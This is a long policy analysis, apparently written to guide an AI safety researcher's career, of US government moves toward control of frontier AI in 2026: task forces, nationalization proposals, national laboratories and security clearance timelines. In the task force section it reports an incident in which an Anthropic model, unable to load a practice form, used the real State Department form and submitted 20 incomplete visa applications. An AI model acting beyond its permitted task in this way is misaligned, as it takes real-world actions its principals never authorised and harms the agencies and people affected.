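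The companies may be worse off in one respect than under formal licensing, which usually comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the government's approach a "shadow AI policy" because it consisted of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. This leaves much to the judgment of individual officials, which matters to anyone deciding whether to join the government. An adviser could have had unusual influence in June, but only in an office involved in the interventions.

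### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised better internal security, independent safety evaluations and more board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests it was not legally binding.

On October 4, Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. He now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name could mislead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the effort to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests, and Trump did not ask it to build anything.

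Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles. None of the four has a background in AI research, so they will depend on advisers for technical judgments.

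The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day window, ending about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The leaders asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). An alignment specialist would have most to add on the third. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

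Its first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the government's response may matter more than the applications. The task force told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system.

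The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but the warning had little legal force. The next practical step came on October 16, when the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In November the task force urged regulators to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force would have less reason to propose this protection if it could compel companies to report.

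The task force could move responsibility for safety away from the government. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, noted that the September accord encouraged companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicted that Clayton would let them form a self-regulatory organization, like the one Clayton oversaw in finance as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, while the government offered guidance and watched for threats to national security.

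By early December, the task force had not announced any stronger powers, and Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI. On December 2, RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) featured an opinion piece by Frances Townsend that still described what the task force had a chance to do.

### How far along the scale?

| Measure | What the government gained | Place on the scale |
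|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February | Nothing directly, since it did not carry out the threat | Soft nationalization, if it had |
| Supply chain risk label, February | Leverage over companies that want defense work | Mild soft nationalization |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Up to 30 days of early access when a company agrees | Voluntary review |
| Memorandum 11, June 5 | Control over the systems it buys, and permission to build its own | Mostly ordinary purchasing, with some groundwork for a state-run project |
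| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, June 12 | Power to take a model off the market | Soft nationalization |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 26 | A delay of about 12 days and knowledge of who had access | Mild soft nationalization |
| August framework | Unknown, because the text is secret | Voluntary review on paper, probably soft nationalization in practice |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | Incident reports and policy advice | Voluntary review, with some pressure |

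The government's strongest measures all concern the release or use of models that companies had already built. Many of the safety decisions that early placement is supposed to influence happen before or during training, and companies still controlled those decisions at the end of 2026. Requiring official approval for large training runs would be a much bigger step toward a government AGI project than delaying another launch.

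On one reading, the government is nevertheless following the path that forecasters described. Mythos was close to the kind of scare that Aschenbrenner thought would change the mood in Washington, and within two months of its announcement the president ordered secret tests of frontier models. Forecasters of soft nationalization expected informal contact with the companies first and formal powers later. Each episode in 2026 also gave officials something they could reuse, such as a benchmark, a precedent for export controls or a channel for reporting incidents.

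On the other reading, the government is still a customer. In an assessment of Memorandum 11 for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen saw the state as a buyer of technology it cannot replicate. The memorandum supports this view, since officials worried about a gap between the models available to the public and those available to intelligence analysts presumably had no better secret model of their own. And when Anthropic refused the military's terms, the department's main response was to stop treating it as an acceptable supplier.

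These readings are more compatible than they seem. Aschenbrenner uses Lockheed Martin as one example of how the project could work. The Defense Department is only a customer of the company, but it has a great deal of control over what the company builds. A government that cannot build frontier AI could similarly direct the companies that do. Its dependence on them is mainly evidence against a crash program run by its own staff. If it directed companies instead, the national security workforce would need people who can judge a company's work more than people who can build AI models.

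The record so far moderately supports a weak version of the first premise, in which the state gains a growing say over frontier AI, but gives little support to the version in which the state runs the research. Joan would be better prepared for the weak version if she learned to evaluate finished models and negotiate with the companies that make them. She should also expect to spend much of her time on hacking and biological weapons, since officials have acted on or asked about those dangers first.

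### Calls for nationalization

Before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, talk of a state takeover of AI labs was mostly limited to AI safety circles, classified policy discussions and speculative scenarios, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* By June the business press was covering it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned other executives that people who wanted to nationalize the leading AI companies had the momentum, and said he had been telling them so for six months.

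Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to acquire half of each large AI company through a tax paid in stock. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes such plans, some senior Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about partnerships that would give the government shares or part of the profits. In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a conditional proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), arguing that both companies had started out promising to put safety before profit and had then given in to the same market incentives as everyone else.

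David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, joked that he could almost support the senator's plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about jobs. But he opposed nationalization, according to a second Fortune article (2026), because it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he thought had already begun. Altman said he had thought about the possibility and that it didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism.

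Most of these proposals are about who should own the companies and share in their profits, whereas Aschenbrenner was worried about secrecy and military power. If the Treasury held half of OpenAI's stock, it might collect dividends and appoint a few directors while OpenAI's staff continued to decide how to train and test its models. That would create few jobs for alignment specialists with security clearances. At the end of October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman came closer to Aschenbrenner's reasoning in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A government that agreed would want to control how companies built AI, as well as who profited from it.

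## Would the Department of Energy's national laboratories host the work?

The Energy Department's national laboratories are the most natural host for an AGI project that the government builds itself. They are a weaker candidate if the government directs companies instead, because the companies have much more AI computing power and employ nearly all the people who know how to train frontier models. Someone who takes a post early has to guess which approach the government will choose and pick an employer that fits it.

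### Secrecy, land and contractors

Harris and Harris expected a superintelligence project to come under the Energy Department, and the department's history helps explain why. It grew out of the Manhattan Project, and nuclear weapons still take up most of its budget. The department requested $53.9 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $32.8 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The department already has guarded sites, classified supercomputers and thousands of scientists with Q clearances.

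The Department of Energy also has land with access to power. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, for AI data centers that private companies would build. A company could train models on one of these sites without any laboratory scientist taking part.

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. The government owns the buildings and equipment, and a company or university hires the staff under a long contract. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, for example. The arrangement dates from the University of California's management of wartime Los Alamos. The scientists are not civil servants, so a contractor can hire them without the federal hiring process and pay them more than the civil service scale allows, although the department reviews the pay it reimburses. This would be an advantage for a project that needed several hundred AI researchers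 quickly, but it would help less with the most sought-after ones, who can earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

The Atomic Energy Act gives the department an unusually strong form of secrecy. Information about nuclear weapons design is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never had a government job. Lawyers call such information "born secret". If a similar rule covered AI, a company researcher who discovered a better training method could break the law by explaining it to a friend.

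The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, not AI, so a training method would not become Restricted Data just because someone discovered it at Los Alamos. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a project at a laboratory would mostly rely on the same classification rules as the NSA and the Department of War. The main exception is a model trained on nuclear weapons designs, because it might be able to reproduce them.

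The laboratories also differ a lot. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons. Ten others belong solely to the department's Office of Science, which funds basic research, and much of their work is unclassified. This group includes Argonne and Oak Ridge, where the department plans to put its new AI supercomputers. A researcher who joined Argonne in 2026 might work with some of the government's best AI hardware and never need a clearance. Safety experts who correctly expected the Energy Department to host the project would therefore still have to choose between laboratories.

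### The Genesis Mission

The department already leads an AI program, the Genesis Mission, that Trump has compared to the Manhattan Project. He launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The energy secretary is responsible for carrying it out, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

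The order mainly requires the department to build the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect the laboratories' supercomputers with federal datasets, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories. A chemist might have an AI agent on the platform propose new battery materials, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best one to a robot to make. Trump gave the department 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem. He also required strict vetting of outside users and compliance with classification rules, so parts of the platform could support secret work.

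The Genesis Mission's comparison with the Manhattan Project is mostly about urgency. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis has 26. They include delivering fusion energy sooner, predicting water supplies and digitizing old nuclear records. Some concern nuclear weapons, including deploying more and better ones. Most of the goals build on research the laboratories were already doing.

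The order provided no money, and much of the early funding came from existing budgets. In December 2025, the department announced its first awards, worth more than $320 million, to begin building the platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Earlier that year, Congress had provided $150 million in new money for civilian AI research and $115 million for the NNSA in a large tax and spending law.

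The program grew quickly in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it in July and selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, completing a first-year cohort of 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

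The larger awards average about $13 million each. One team will build a computer model of an experimental fusion reactor, another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will use AI to run particle accelerators. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the weapons laboratories, lead 13 of the projects announced in July, but *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) lists their subjects as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

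In October, 11 companies also pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google contributed too. Credits let scientists use the companies' products, which could make the laboratories more dependent on those companies without helping laboratory staff learn to build frontier models.

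Funding for the program's largest budget request is still uncertain. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2027 for the office that oversees Genesis, and that office received no funding of its own in 2026. In its budget, the White House linked the money to seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The money would come from funds Congress had already approved for hydrogen energy, according to the American Institute of Physics.

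The House spending bill gave the office nothing and put more money into the Office of Science instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing its last spending bills for the year on November 16. Four days later, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil disputed claims that he was diverting other research funds to Genesis. A government that believed it was racing to build AGI would probably not have left the program's funding this unsettled.

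### Genesis and AGI

In June 2026 Trump extended Genesis to national security. Section 4(d) of Memorandum 11 directs the energy secretary to work through Genesis with other agencies, and with private companies, on "applying AI to national security missions". This makes the laboratories a more likely host, because staff from the Energy Department and the security agencies will get used to working together on AI. But the clause is about using AI, and the White House did not ask the laboratories to build AGI.

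There is no public evidence that any laboratory trains frontier models. The founding order calls for "scientific foundation models", large models trained on data such as protein structures or the results of physics experiments. Argonne has trained language models for science under the name AuroraGPT, but they are much smaller than the companies' leading models. The Department of Energy's main page on the program, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), has an August 2026 headline announcing a call for applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If anyone can download the resulting models, the initiative would be nearly the opposite of a secret AGI project.

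IFP thinks industry has led even in scientific AI models, and advises the department to ask what a new model would add before paying for one. That is sensible for a science program, but if the department follows this advice, its staff will get little practice at the kind of model training an AGI project would require.

The founding order doesn't mention alignment, and none of the 26 challenges is about it. Memorandum 11 called for steerability research but provided no money for it. The closest existing work is probably on AI security. Oak Ridge, for instance, has had a Center for AI Security Research since 2023, which studies how attackers could exploit AI systems. A researcher there might learn to detect tampered training data, which is also useful in alignment, but that is different from checking whether a model has developed its own goals.

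An earlier plan was closer to what supporters of early placement have in mind. Under President Biden, the department proposed a program called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which included computing on the scale of frontier AI and research on making models safe and trustworthy. The program never got past planning, but the proposal suggests that the department would want this work if a president offered it.

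### Ten times the power

In November 2025 the Energy Department had the three fastest supercomputers on the TOP500, the standard world ranking: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. China has since taken the lead in conventional supercomputing, according to IFP. The ranking is a poor guide to AI computing power, because it measures the kind of arithmetic used in scientific simulations and most companies do not enter their AI data centers.

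Electricity use gives a rough comparison. The three American machines together draw about 93 megawatts, according to the TOP500. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers, about ten times as much. The gap in AI computing capacity is probably larger, because newer chips do more AI work per watt.

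The laboratories also can't simply give their computers to an AGI project. The government built the El Capitan supercomputer mainly to simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them, so the project would have to compete with the weapons program for time on it.

New machines will narrow the gap only a little. AIP reported that two of them, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox at Argonne, were due in 2026. Argonne also plans a much larger one, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip, including its share of the server, uses a little under 2 kilowatts, so Solstice would need roughly 180 megawatts, about a fifth of what Colossus 2 already has.

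A president who wanted the laboratories to train an AGI could therefore wait years for new data centers or use the companies' existing ones. In a race with China, waiting would be hard to defend. The project might still have its headquarters at Oak Ridge and its classified meetings at Livermore, but the training would happen in a company's buildings.

### The rival hosts

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect the AI systems used in national security and to help American AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies. Memorandum 11 gave the center a leading role in the government's security partnerships with AI companies, and the White House told the NSA's director to help write standard methods for testing national security AI. Few organizations are better than the NSA at keeping secrets, and it may learn more about unreleased models than any other agency because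 its director decides which models the June executive order covers. But the order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and no public evidence suggests that the NSA trains frontier models.

**The Department of War** has far more money than the others and has long directed private companies through contracts. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If Aschenbrenner is right that the project will resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, the department is the obvious host. Its dispute with Anthropic is a reason for doubt, because a project that needed several companies to cooperate might go better under an agency that had not recently tried to punish one of them.

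**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, a Commerce Department office, has the most relevant experience testing frontier AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. An alignment specialist would probably find more colleagues with similar interests there than at the other agencies.

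CAISI is small, however, and the Commerce Department is not a national security agency. Trump did not address Memorandum 11 to the commerce secretary. But the department took Mythos and Fable off the market a week after the memorandum, so it can matter a great deal from outside the national security agencies. CAISI seems more likely to supply testers to a secret project than to run one.

Leaving the work at the companies' own sites would be fastest. The government could put guards at the data centers and station officials inside, much as Harris and Harris proposed. The main difficulty is the weak security that worried Aschenbrenner, but the government could improve it over time, probably more quickly than it could match the companies' computing power from nothing.

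The best guess about the host depends on the form of government control:

| Form of control | Where training would probably happen | Who would probably oversee safety |
|---|---|---|
| Crash program on government computers | A new site under the Energy Department | Laboratory staff and researchers hired from companies |
| Joint venture with the companies | Company data centers under guard | Energy Department officials, with help from the NSA |
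| Soft nationalization | Company data centers | The NSA and CAISI |
| Military contracts | Company data centers | The Department of War |

The laboratories are clearly the most likely host only for a crash program, which is the option least supported by the evidence from 2026. They could also have a significant role in a joint venture, but mostly in oversight and testing.

### Where safety staff sit now

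The government and AI companies already test models together for nuclear risk. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in 2024 to find out whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This is hard for a company to test alone because its staff can't legally see the information needed to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct.

NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. NNSA experts gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish the two, and Anthropic's engineers used the list to train the classifier. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had been right about 96% of the time in early tests on artificial conversations, and that the company had begun using it on real ones.

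In this arrangement, NNSA's cleared weapons experts could recognize a dangerous answer, but only Anthropic, whose staff understood the model, could change the model or put a filter on it. An alignment specialist's expertise is in models, so if a government AGI project divided the work the same way, Joan would be more useful at Anthropic than at Livermore.

Another precedent better supports placing safety experts early. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories to use. Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. Most of the company's researchers can't watch what a model does on such a network. If the model started giving subtly wrong answers about weapons, someone with a Q clearance would have to notice and work out why. That person would need to understand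 both models and weapons, and the laboratories probably have few people who understand both.

A third arrangement mixed the two. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, set up a task force to test models for national security risks. The task force had members from the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies. The laboratories contributed experts on particular dangers, and the institute coordinated the testing. Someone at any of these agencies could have taken part, which suggests that the choice of agency may matter less for testing than for training.

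The national laboratories have plenty of people who could join this work. The Genesis Mission can draw on about 40,000 of the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff, according to insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum 'Genesis Mission' Research Platform* (2025). Only some know much about AI, but a few hundred would be enough to fill most of a project's testing posts. Joan's advantage would have to be her knowledge of alignment, since many of them would already have clearances and the trust of their managers.

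Having to choose an agency also lowers her chance of success. If she gives the Energy Department a 40% chance of hosting the project, and her post would be useless if another agency hosted it, the 24% chance in her earlier example falls to about 10%. It would fall less if she took a job that other agencies would value, such as testing frontier models with staff from the NSA and CAISI. A job applying AI to fusion research at a national laboratory would give her less to offer them.

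## How long does a security clearance take, and who cannot get one?

In 2026, contractors' employees waited about eight months on average for a Top Secret clearance, and non-US citizens could not get one. An American who already has a clearance therefore has a lead over one who does not. But a government that wanted to move quickly could remove most of that lead, because the president controls most of the rules that create it.

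### From sponsor to compartment

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An agency, or a company with classified work, must first pick them for a job that requires access to classified information. The company also needs a facility clearance, an official approval to handle classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* calls getting and keeping a facility clearance a major burden for companies new to defense contracting.

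Federal rules require contractors to request as few clearances as they can and not to build up a "cache of cleared employees", according to Jones's guide for employers, *DCSA Processing Times*. A nonprofit therefore could not simply request clearances for 50 alignment researchers in case a government AGI project began. To be cleared early, each researcher would have to take a job that already involved classified information.

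Candidates also fill out a form listing their past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel and contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. If they leave something out, investigators may send the case back, which adds 12.5 days on average.

Investigators then check records and, for Top Secret, interview the candidate and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work, and according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025) it is also responsible for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions. Officials decide using the 13 SEAD 4 guidelines, which cover subjects such as foreign influence, money and drugs. Few of these contain automatic bars. Officials look at the whole person, but they must resolve any doubt against the applicant.

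Some employers, including the CIA and the NSA, also require their staff to take a polygraph test, but most defense department jobs with a Top Secret clearance do not.

The last step is admission to a compartment, which is up to the agency that controls it. Jones found no published figures on how long this takes, so the official processing times omit a step that everyone joining a secret AGI project would probably have to take. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, contractors said that the process for nominating their staff for Sensitive Compartmented Information was inefficient and had not improved in over a year.

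### Processing times

| Who and what | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, average of all cases | Latest in 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors, fastest 90% of cases | October to December 2025 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90% | January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Whole government, fastest 90% | July to September 2025 | 220 days | 109 days |

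The contractor figures in the first row are the most useful for planning because they include the slow cases. ClearanceJobs breaks the 243 days down into 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. It warns against comparing this total with older ones, such as the 227 days in its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), because the older totals leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

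The government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which runs vetting reform across the agencies, wants the process to take 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. The reported time fell from 220 days to 148 in half a year, but the 148 may be partly an estimate, because Jones noticed that the council had published the same number as a projection a quarter earlier.

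Waits were once much longer. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), a senator recalled that after hackers stole the government's background check files in 2014, pending investigations reached about 750,000 and a Top Secret clearance took around two years.

The number of pending cases is growing again, although it is hard to say how fast. It fell to about 98,000 in January 2026. By the summer it had risen to 121,000 according to the Performance Accountability Council's main report, or to more than 152,000 according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Congress's auditors at GAO had already criticized the quality of clearance data. Their *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 36 of the 42 processing times they checked, from seven agencies, were inaccurate. Agencies say they have since fixed the calculation.

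In June, a DCSA official said AI was making small decisions in background checks and passing the results to a person, and the agency claimed this was cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That may be true of particular tasks, but not of the whole process. Even if AI cut the investigation for a contractor's Top Secret clearance to zero days, the other two stages would still take 146 days.

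AI could also speed up the decision stage. DCSA's strategic plan for 2026 to 2028 calls for software to support the officials who decide, and for video interviews as the default. A service called eVetting already automates decisions in simpler cases, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies use it. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told C4ISRNET in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) that such tools are for helping human analysts judge context and intent. An AI researcher with coauthors in four countries would still need that human judgment, because their foreign history is complicated.

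### Starting before the decision

The council estimates that about 80% of people start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. The preliminary check took an average of 24 days for Top Secret-level jobs in the second quarter of 2026. A new recruit may start without access to classified information and spend months on unclassified tasks.

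A contractor's employee needs an interim clearance to see classified information sooner. According to Jones, the person must be a US citizen, investigators must have found nothing adverse, and the clearance normally lasts no more than a year. Officials can withdraw it, and the holder cannot appeal. An interim Top Secret clearance covers ordinary Top Secret material, but most holders cannot use it to see nuclear weapons data, and whoever controls a compartment decides whether to accept an interim clearance. Nobody publishes how long interim clearances take.

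A project leader could therefore have a particular researcher at work within weeks, if security officials were willing to take the risk.

### Two researchers and one announcement

Suppose Joan takes the defense agency job and her employer starts her clearance on December 7, 2026. Her friend, call him Owen, goes to the AI company. On January 8, 2029, the government announces an AGI project under the Department of War, and both of them ask to join that day. If both clearances take the contractor average of 243 days, their dates look like this:

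| Date | Joan | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Her clearance process begins | Works at the AI company |
| August 7, 2027 | Receives Top Secret clearance | Still at the company |
| January 8, 2029 | Asks to transfer to the project | His clearance process begins |
| January 10, 2029 | The project accepts her clearance | Waiting |
| February 1, 2029 | Waiting for a compartment, or already in | Could start unclassified work |
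| September 8, 2029 | Eight months in, at best | Receives Top Secret clearance |

In the best case for early placement, Joan has a lead of almost eight months. That might be long enough to help choose the project's first safety tests and decide who can stop a training run. Owen's wait could be longer if he had to go through federal hiring first, or if his case were a slow one.

But if the project gave Owen an interim clearance and accepted it for the compartment, her lead would shrink to a few weeks. Security officials would have to want him badly enough to do this, and they probably would if the project were short of people who understand frontier models.

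Joan also had her clearance 17 months before she needed it. If clearance were the only reason to start early, she could have stayed at a company until the spring of 2028 and still been ready in time. The experience and trust she would gain in government have to justify any longer stay there.

The two-day transfer time in the table is official, but it covers only moves within the Department of War to jobs that require the same level of clearance or a lower one. The council plans to publish figures for the rest of the government when its records are good enough. If the Energy Department hosted the project instead, its officials could probably rely on Joan's existing investigation to grant a Q clearance, but they might want further checks. An interim clearance would be harder to move, because agencies don't have to accept one another's.

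### Leaving a cleared job

People lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it, but they can remain eligible for it afterward. The council's count of people eligible for Department of War secrets includes some who have left. Under the traditional rule, a new employer can restore a lapsed clearance without a full new investigation if the gap is under two years and the earlier checks are still current. The government is adding a formal process for people who return, called re-establishment of trust, to its central records.

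This makes a shorter early placement possible. Joan could leave the agency in early 2028, spend the rest of the year learning how a frontier company works, and still return quickly when the project began in January 2029. She would keep most of the advantage of her clearance, though some officials who knew her would have left their posts.

A clearance holder's obligations continue after they leave the job. They must keep the secrets they learned for life, and anyone admitted to Sensitive Compartmented Information must submit related writing for government review before publishing it. This is a real drawback for researchers who hope to return to publishing on alignment.

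### The barriers for AI safety researchers

**Citizenship** is the firmest barrier. Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen limited access when it has a compelling need for their special expertise, but only for a specific project, and only to information that the United States could release to their home country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. Contractors' foreign employees can get access only to information classified Secret or lower. This limited access might be useful for a British cryptographer, but it would be close to worthless for a Chinese citizen on an AGI project meant to stay ahead of China.

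The barrier matters because so much of the field comes from abroad. Three recent figures measure slightly different things:

- As of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.
- Just Security also reports that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, took their first degree in China. Five years earlier it was 29%.
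- Nearly half of top-tier AI researchers worldwide come from China by some measures, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which judges this by where they took their first degree.

None of these figures measures citizenship. Some of the 70% are Americans who studied overseas, and others have become citizens since arriving, so the share who are legally ineligible must be lower. The figures also cover AI researchers in general, so they may not hold for alignment researchers.

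A non-citizen who wants to work on AI safety for the US government has few other routes. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or three if they are married to an American. That wait is long if the project is due by 2029. Some national laboratory research is unclassified and open to foreigners, although the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee has held a hearing on the risks of letting people from certain countries work there. Researchers from allied countries could seek a clearance from their own governments, which might later send them to work with the Americans.

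**Foreign family and contacts** don't automatically disqualify a citizen. Officials ask how close the ties are, which country is involved, and whether its government could use them to put pressure on the applicant. A sister in Toronto is unlikely to cause trouble, but parents in Shanghai whom the applicant calls every week might, even if the applicant has been an American since childhood. Professional contacts count too, and an alignment researcher may have worked with people in China because both countries need to solve alignment.

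**Dual nationality** does not in itself disqualify an applicant either. Adjudicators look at whether the person acts as though they prefer the other country, for instance by taking a job with its government or hiding that they hold its passport.

**Current drug use** is a stricter barrier. Federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses a controlled drug unlawfully, and recreational marijuana counts even in states that allow it. Officials can overlook past use if it was infrequent, happened long enough ago, and seems unlikely to recur. Lying about drug use is often worse than the use, since it gives officials a reason to doubt the rest of the form.

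**Finances** cause trouble when an applicant has large unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns or money they can't explain. Wealth is fine if the records account for it, so an engineer's several million dollars in company shares should not be a problem.

A less familiar guideline, on outside activities, could affect AI safety experts more than most applicants. It applies to paid or volunteer work for organizations that publish on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology, as many AI policy groups do. Such work is rarely a reason for refusal, but the applicant has to disclose it and may have to give it up.

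### Could the president skip the queue?

A president can change most of the clearance rules for American citizens, because the citizenship rule, the guidelines and the order of the steps come largely from executive orders and directives. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the president's control over access to secrets comes primarily from the Constitution. Congress has set some limits, including the ban on clearing current drug users, but none would keep out a typical company engineer.

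On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump blamed a backlog for delays in clearing White House staff. He ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, for everyone on a list drawn up by the White House counsel, for up to six months. A president could do the same for 300 AI researchers in an afternoon, and wartime governments have gone further.

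The system also has the capacity to investigate them properly afterwards. DCSA completed 142,800 Top Secret-level investigations in a year, according to *Overbaugh Written Statement* (2026), testimony to a House committee. Clearing 5,000 company employees would add about 3.5% to that total.

Ordinary agencies don't get this treatment. In September 2026, about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance at CISA, the federal agency that defends civilian networks, according to its acting director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the existing system cannot bring in outside AI talent as quickly as a national security crisis would require. That is a good reason to expect delays unless someone senior intervenes, but someone would intervene for an AGI project that had the president's attention.

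Foreign researchers are harder to clear because the obstacle is political as well as administrative. A president could rewrite the citizenship rule, but would then have to defend giving Chinese nationals access to a project meant to beat China. The government could affect fewer people by restricting only the most sensitive work. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

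### Vetting staff where they already work

The government has begun to consider vetting AI company employees before any AGI project begins. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that in Memorandum 11, the White House gave agencies 120 days to set up company partnerships that may include such vetting. That put the deadline in early October 2026.

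The June export controls on Mythos and Fable covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic had to cut off its own foreign employees' access to the models until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to press reports cited by Just Security.

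Just Security proposes vetting employees according to the harm they could do. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, would also answer questions about their travel, business and contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face continuous monitoring and something close to a clearance investigation, using factors adapted from SEAD 4.

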